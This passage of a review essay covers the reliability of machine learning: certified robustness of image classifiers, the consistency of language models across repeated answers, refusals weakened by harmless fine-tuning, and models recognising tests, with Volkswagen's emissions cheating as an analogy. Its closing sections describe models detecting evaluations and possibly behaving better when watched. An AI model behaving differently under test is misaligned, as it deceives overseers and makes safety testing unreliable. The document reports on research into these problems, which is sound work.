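Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a network to treat clean and noisy versions of a picture alike. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, first cleaned each noisy copy with an image-generating model, and trained the classifier on the cases that it cleaned worst. Their figures are the highest in the table, but they come from only 100 test images, so the 74% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

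Certifying an image still takes a lot of computation. Cohen's team needed 110 seconds per image on a single graphics chip, and at that speed the full ImageNet test of 50,000 images would take over 1,500 hours. Lei's best model took 101 seconds on a newer chip. A smaller version with a tenth as many copies took 6 seconds and certified 45% of images at radius 1. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026), Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski still considered smoothing too computationally demanding for many uses, even with 2,000 copies per image.

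Several groups have found methods that need less computation, but these weaken the guarantee or add a condition to it. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote in one pass, which loses less than one percentage point of certified accuracy. They check its errors on a sample of images, so the guarantee assumes that later images come from the same source. Lin and colleagues replace the noisy copies with a formula that treats most of the network as a linear function near the image. They derive this approximation for small noise, but useful smoothing noise is large.

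Zargarbashi's team also certifies with one pass, but their guarantee holds only on average across images. In their main example, an attacker can change the answer on at most 5% of images without the certificate detecting it. These could be 50 images out of 1,000, all showing the same kind of object.

### Proved and unproved robustness

For a given classifier and set of permitted changes, true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, the lower bound, and accuracy under attack, the upper bound. The gap between them can be wide. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which tested software that detects intruders on computer networks, accuracy under attack was up to 30 percentage points higher than certified accuracy. This comparison is rough because the two tests measured change differently and the attack, which used a substitute model,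 was fairly weak.

The gap is also large for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the best defended models keep about 75% accuracy under attacks that may change each colour value by up to 8. Such changes can have a total size of up to 1.74. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 46.6% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1, and the share at 1.74 must be lower. Part of this gap exists because a proof for radius 1.74 must also cover large changes to a few pixels, which the limit of 8 forbids.

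On ImageNet, even a limit of 4 per colour value, on the scale of 0 to 255, allows a total change of 6.1, about three times the largest radius in the table above. Ordinary edits can exceed these radii too. Brightening a whole photograph by 3 on the same scale is hardly visible, but it is a total change of 4.6. The classifier would probably still give the right answer, but the certificate doesn't prove that it would.

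### Rounding and sampling errors

The proof treats colour values and noise as exact numbers, but computers round them. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an example in which the standard method certified a radius of 1.26 although a change of 0.8 altered the answer. It also produces false certificates for CIFAR-10 images. The paper's corrected method runs at about the same speed and gave very similar results for the image classifiers tested, so rounding had probably not inflated the published figures much. An attacker could still exploit rounding errors in an uncorrected program.

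Sampling is another source of error. If each certificate has 99.9% confidence, up to about 50 of 50,000 could be wrong. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical, and say that a lower error rate would take many more copies. But with 100,000 copies, cutting the permitted error chance from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest radius only from 1.91 to 1.82, which seems a modest reduction.

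### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". They mainly object that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Suppose a classifier ignores the image and outputs "cat" 75% of the time. With σ = 0.5, every picture gets a certified radius of about 0.34. Researchers use the correct labels to exclude wrong answers from certified accuracy, but a user doesn't have those labels. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a horse so that the classifier labels it "ship", the user may receive a certificate for "ship".

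The standard reply is that a certificate still works if the user knows the attacker's limit. Suppose the attacker can make changes of at most 0.3, and the picture that arrives has a certified radius of 0.5. The original then lies within that radius, so the attack did not change the classifier's answer. Cullen's team accepts this. But if the attacker can make a change of 0.8, the original may lie outside the radius, and the certificate may apply to a wrong answer caused by the attack.

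The dispute is mostly about whether anyone can set such a limit, which is difficult in practice. Someone who uploads a file can change it as much as they like, and even an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed could rotate the picture or brighten it slightly. Refusing every uncertified answer would also reject many ordinary photographs. In Zargarbashi's test, smoothing failed to certify 30% of those from ImageNet at a radius of only 0.14.

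Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who sees the certificates learns where not to search, and recommend showing them only to trusted people. They agree that a partial guarantee helps, but fear that the word "guarantee" will make users neglect other precautions.

The case for certification is stronger than this suggests when the alternative is an untested defence. Apart from the small allowance for sampling and rounding errors, no new attack within the certified radius can lower Cohen's 49%, whereas better attacks reduced the accuracy of several of the 2018 defences to almost zero. The fear of complacency is reasonable, but Cullen's team gives no example, and there may be few certified systems to learn from. In 2022, *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, another study of rounding errors, reported no known certified systems in use.

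## Language models whose good behaviour varies with repetition, retraining and testing

A certificate for an image classifier covers small changes to a picture, but a language model can answer the very same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. This happens because the model writes text one short piece at a time and usually picks each piece partly at random. Its behaviour can also change when a company trains it further, and perhaps when it recognises that it is being tested.

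### Easy questions asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that need the same skill but change the names, layout or details.

The researchers collected six answers to each question and calculated the chance that four of them, picked at random, would all be right. If five of the six are right, that chance is one in three. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all sixteen answers are right.

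| Model | Right on one try | Right on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try and averaged 86% on all sixteen. In nearly every family, even the weaker models got at least one of the sixteen right. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the ability to solve these problems. That is generous, since one success in sixteen could come from an easier variation or a lucky guess.

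About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Reasoning for longer before answering helped models much less on visual tasks than on text tasks. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised the sixteen-try score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose one model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked, and its errors are independent. Another always answers 97% of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong. Both score about 97% when each question is asked once. If a tester repeats each question and counts only those with no wrong answers, the first model's score falls as the number of repetitions grows, while the second's stays at 97%.

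| Tries at each question | Right 97% of the time on every question | Always right on 97% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 5 | 86% | 97% |
| 16 | 61% | 97% |

A user of the first model can ask three times and take the majority answer, which is right 99.7% of the time. When the second model makes a mistake, asking again only produces the same mistake.

The best models in the exam are closer to the second kind. Each family's sixteen tries consist of four tries at each of four questions, so a model of the second kind would pass about 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the families if its bad questions were scattered at random. A model of the first kind would pass 61%. The top five averaged 86%, which matches the five-try figure in the table only by coincidence. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all four tries for 97.5% of questions and on at least one of four for 97.9%, so nearly all its errors were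 on questions it got wrong every time.

Asking a question once will usually expose an error of this kind, but only if the tester happens to choose the version that causes it. Among the twelve best models, in most families where a model failed at all, it failed on only one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. The models gave 78 wrong answers to it in 108 tries, compared with 11 in 324 for the other three versions.

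### How the choice of questions affects the result

Kelly's team deliberately looked for weak spots, keeping an original question only if at least one of five models available in mid-2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They chose the variations in a similar way. This is a mild form of the search in an adaptive test. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how models do on easy questions in general, which they probably get wrong less often. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so it did not choose the questions to defeat those models.

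Some failures might come from ambiguous questions. To limit this, the researchers dropped 64 of their 315 candidate families because fewer than three out of four people solved the original question, and another 115 after checking for unclear wording and wrong answer keys. They then had a model review the remaining wrong answers, and it classified about 3% of them as possibly correct. The reviewer was one of the models tested and may make some of the same mistakes as the others, but ambiguity would have to be far more common than this to explain the results.

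People working without calculators answered 90.8% of the exam's final original questions correctly, which is below the best models' score on one try. Nobody gave them the variations or asked them the same question again, so their sixteen-try score is unknown.

Newer models do much better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed all sixteen tries in 54% of families, and GPT-6.2 Sol did so in 87%. Neither model was used to select the questions, but the closely related GPT-5.5 was, which may slightly inflate the gain.

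### Tasks with many steps

A small error rate matters more when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself. If each of 20 steps succeeds 97% of the time and any failure ruins the task, the agent finishes 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of its tasks. To finish 97%, it would need to get each step right 99.85% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can finish more tasks with the same error rate per step.

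Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar rule fitted the results of agents on a set of research and engineering tasks. The rule assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task, so that

chance of success = 0.5^(t / h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. With a half-life of one hour, an agent has an 80% chance of success on a 19-minute task, but a 99% chance only on tasks of under a minute.

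The rule may overestimate how often agents succeed on short tasks. It implies that tasks agents complete 80% of the time are about three times shorter than those they complete 50% of the time, while *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that they are four to six times shorter. The study had too few tasks to measure the length at which agents succeed 95% of the time, which someone would need to know before leaving an agent unattended.

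*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports a much steeper drop in one domain, where the success rate of models in the GPT-5 family fell from 93% to 7% over four increasing task lengths. These agents all used models from 2025 or earlier, and current agents can complete much longer tasks.

Researchers agree less about whether consistency is improving. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in two benchmarks. Their consistency score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², so an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. Over that period, accuracy rose substantially but consistency improved little.

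This does not contradict the large gains on Kelly's exam. A model that goes from always failing a question to always answering it correctly improves its exam result but not its consistency score, because Rabanser's team wanted to measure consistency separately from ability. One of the team's benchmarks had errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When the team removed these tasks, accuracy rose but consistency did not reliably improve.

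### Harmless retraining that weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous help, then test how often the models refuse. Many customers later fine-tune these models, which means training them further on their own examples. The developer's test results may not hold for a fine-tuned model, even if all the customer's examples are harmless.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. They gave each version 288 harmful requests and counted how many it answered. For 84 versions, the share answered was at least 10 percentage points higher than for the original model. The original Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.7% of the requests. Of its 15 versions made with the team's main training method, nine answered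 between 34% and 59%, and the other six at most 1.4%.

The effect on refusals depended largely on the training data. Training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions usually left refusals intact, while training on general instructions often weakened them. Repeating the same training with different random choices also changed the share of harmful requests that the model answered, typically by 5 percentage points and in one case by 26. A customer who repeats the training therefore has to repeat the safety test, as D'Amour's team found with image classifiers.

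*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss, in an experiment where training on 100 harmless examples raised the same Llama model's share of harmful answers from 6% to 75%. This training was unusually harsh, since the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell from 69% to 55%. A customer might have rejected that version as less capable without checking its refusals.

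### Why refusals are fragile

One explanation is that some safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to a version of Llama 2 that had received no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 69% of them. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2%. Safety training can therefore look very successful even if it teaches a model little more than how to begin its answers. The researchers also compared models before and after safety training and found that their word choices differed most at the start of an answer. Later training that makes other openings more likely could then undo much of the effect.

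Cao's results fit this account. The team built a simple classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It worked almost perfectly at the end of the request in every fine-tuned version, including those that answered most harmful requests. But just before the answer began, the separation between the two kinds of request shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions that refused less, compared with 87% in the others. So the fine-tuned models' internal numbers still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but this difference had less influence on how the models started to answer.

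This evidence is only a correlation, because the model may not use a signal that can be read from it. Guo and colleagues went further by copying internal numbers from the last layer of a safety-trained model into its fine-tuned version. This restored 97% of the original preference for starting with a refusal.

However, the first words of an answer do not fully explain whether it is harmful. When Guo's team made two fine-tuned models begin their answers with a refusal, the share of harmful answers fell from 60% to 2% in one model but only from 86% to 35% in the other.

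### Whether safety training can last

Adding examples of refusals to the customer's data helps somewhat. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports an early test in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, after fine-tuning on harmless data, gave highly harmful answers to 32% of harmful requests. Mixing in 500 safety examples lowered the figure to 20%, and using 1,000 did not lower it further.

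Limiting how much fine-tuning can change a model protects it at first, but less as the number of training examples grows. With such a limit, the Llama model in Guo's experiment gave harmful answers to only 2% of requests after training on 100 examples, but 45% after 5,000. At 100 examples, it had lost little general knowledge. Most of Cao's versions used the same kind of limit, and many still refused fewer requests after fine-tuning. Testing a model after fine-tuning it on a few examples would therefore overstate how well the limit protects it when there are many.

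Developers can also try to make the original training affect more of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged safety training that reduced the chance of unsafe words well past the opening. On the measure used, the effect between the 20th and 100th pieces of text was 2.7 times as strong as with standard training. The method should help if the first-words explanation is right, but this figure does not measure how well the training survives fine-tuning.

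*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. All four models tested kept most of the gain from safety training after a second stage that trained only for helpfulness. For example, a model that scores 40 for safety with helpfulness training alone, 80 with safety training alone, and 70 with safety training followed by helpfulness training would have kept 30 of the 40 points gained, or 75%. The difference from Cao's results might come from the kind of safety behaviour or the training data, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

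Tests of whether an improvement lasts need a comparison with the untreated model. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) concerns training that makes models less likely to follow cues in a prompt. Harmless fine-tuning afterwards appeared to remove 19% to 45% of the improvement in Gemma models, but it also made the untreated model more likely to follow cues. Once the researchers subtracted that increase, the loss was too small to distinguish from zero. Users would still see the worse behaviour, though the cause would not be a weakness in the corrective training.

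A small number of safety examples can restore refusals lost in fine-tuning. Guo's team brought harmful answers back to 0% with 10 examples after the small fine-tuning job, and 50 were enough after the large one. A customer has to test the fine-tuned model to find out whether it needs them.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Retesting does not help if the system behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. About 590,000 cars from the model years 2009 to 2016 had such software. Volkswagen programmed the cars to do this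 deliberately, and in January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felony charges and pay a criminal penalty of 2.8 billion dollars.

Further laboratory tests would have kept giving the same good result. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* traces the discovery to researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, whose 2014 work raised questions about the cars' emissions on the road. In September 2015 EPA announced it would also screen cars for such software.

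### How often models recognise a test

A language model can learn to distinguish tests from real use during training, without anyone programming it to, because real conversations tend to be more informal and less planned than test questions.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of conversations and agent tasks came from tests or real use. Of the 746 records, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which Li's team built on, had found AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are better at telling tests from real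 use.

Part of such a score can come from a shortcut. If the real conversations and the tests come from different models, a judge can separate them by writing style, much as the pneumonia networks relied on the hospital. Li and colleagues found that all the judges rated real conversations with Claude models as less test-like than those with other companies' models, and they corrected for some of this effect.

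These figures measure what models can do when asked directly, and the question itself may make them suspect a test. Another measure is how often models mention being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of its own aims. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, which shows the rate of such remarks rising from 20% to 80% during training.

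A model may register the difference between a test and real use even when its output doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7. The classifiers may have relied partly on ordinary differences in wording between the two sets.

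### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test can change how a model behaves, though it does not have to. Several groups, including Anthropic, have strengthened or weakened the internal signals linked to recognising tests, and Li and colleagues report that this changed behaviour relevant to safety. These experiments do not measure how much a model's behaviour in tests differs from its behaviour in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might behave better because it is being tested, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

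Even a modest effect could distort a test of rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers would then see misbehaviour in about 2 of every 1,000 tests.

More realistic tests would reduce the gap, and Li's benchmark can help by identifying which tests are easiest to recognise. But realism is hard to achieve. One method has the model under test rewrite the last few replies in a real conversation. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style still affected the judges after the last nine messages were rewritten. They recommend using real conversations from the same family of models, which a developer may not have before releasing a new model.

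Monitoring real use is the closest equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on the road. It can also catch changes after release, which are one reason Rabanser and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests over time and under varied conditions. By the rule of three used for the shuttle, a company would have to review about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000. A large company has that many, but would probably need another model to review them, and that model could miss the same faults. Monitoring also finds a fault only after a user has been exposed to it.
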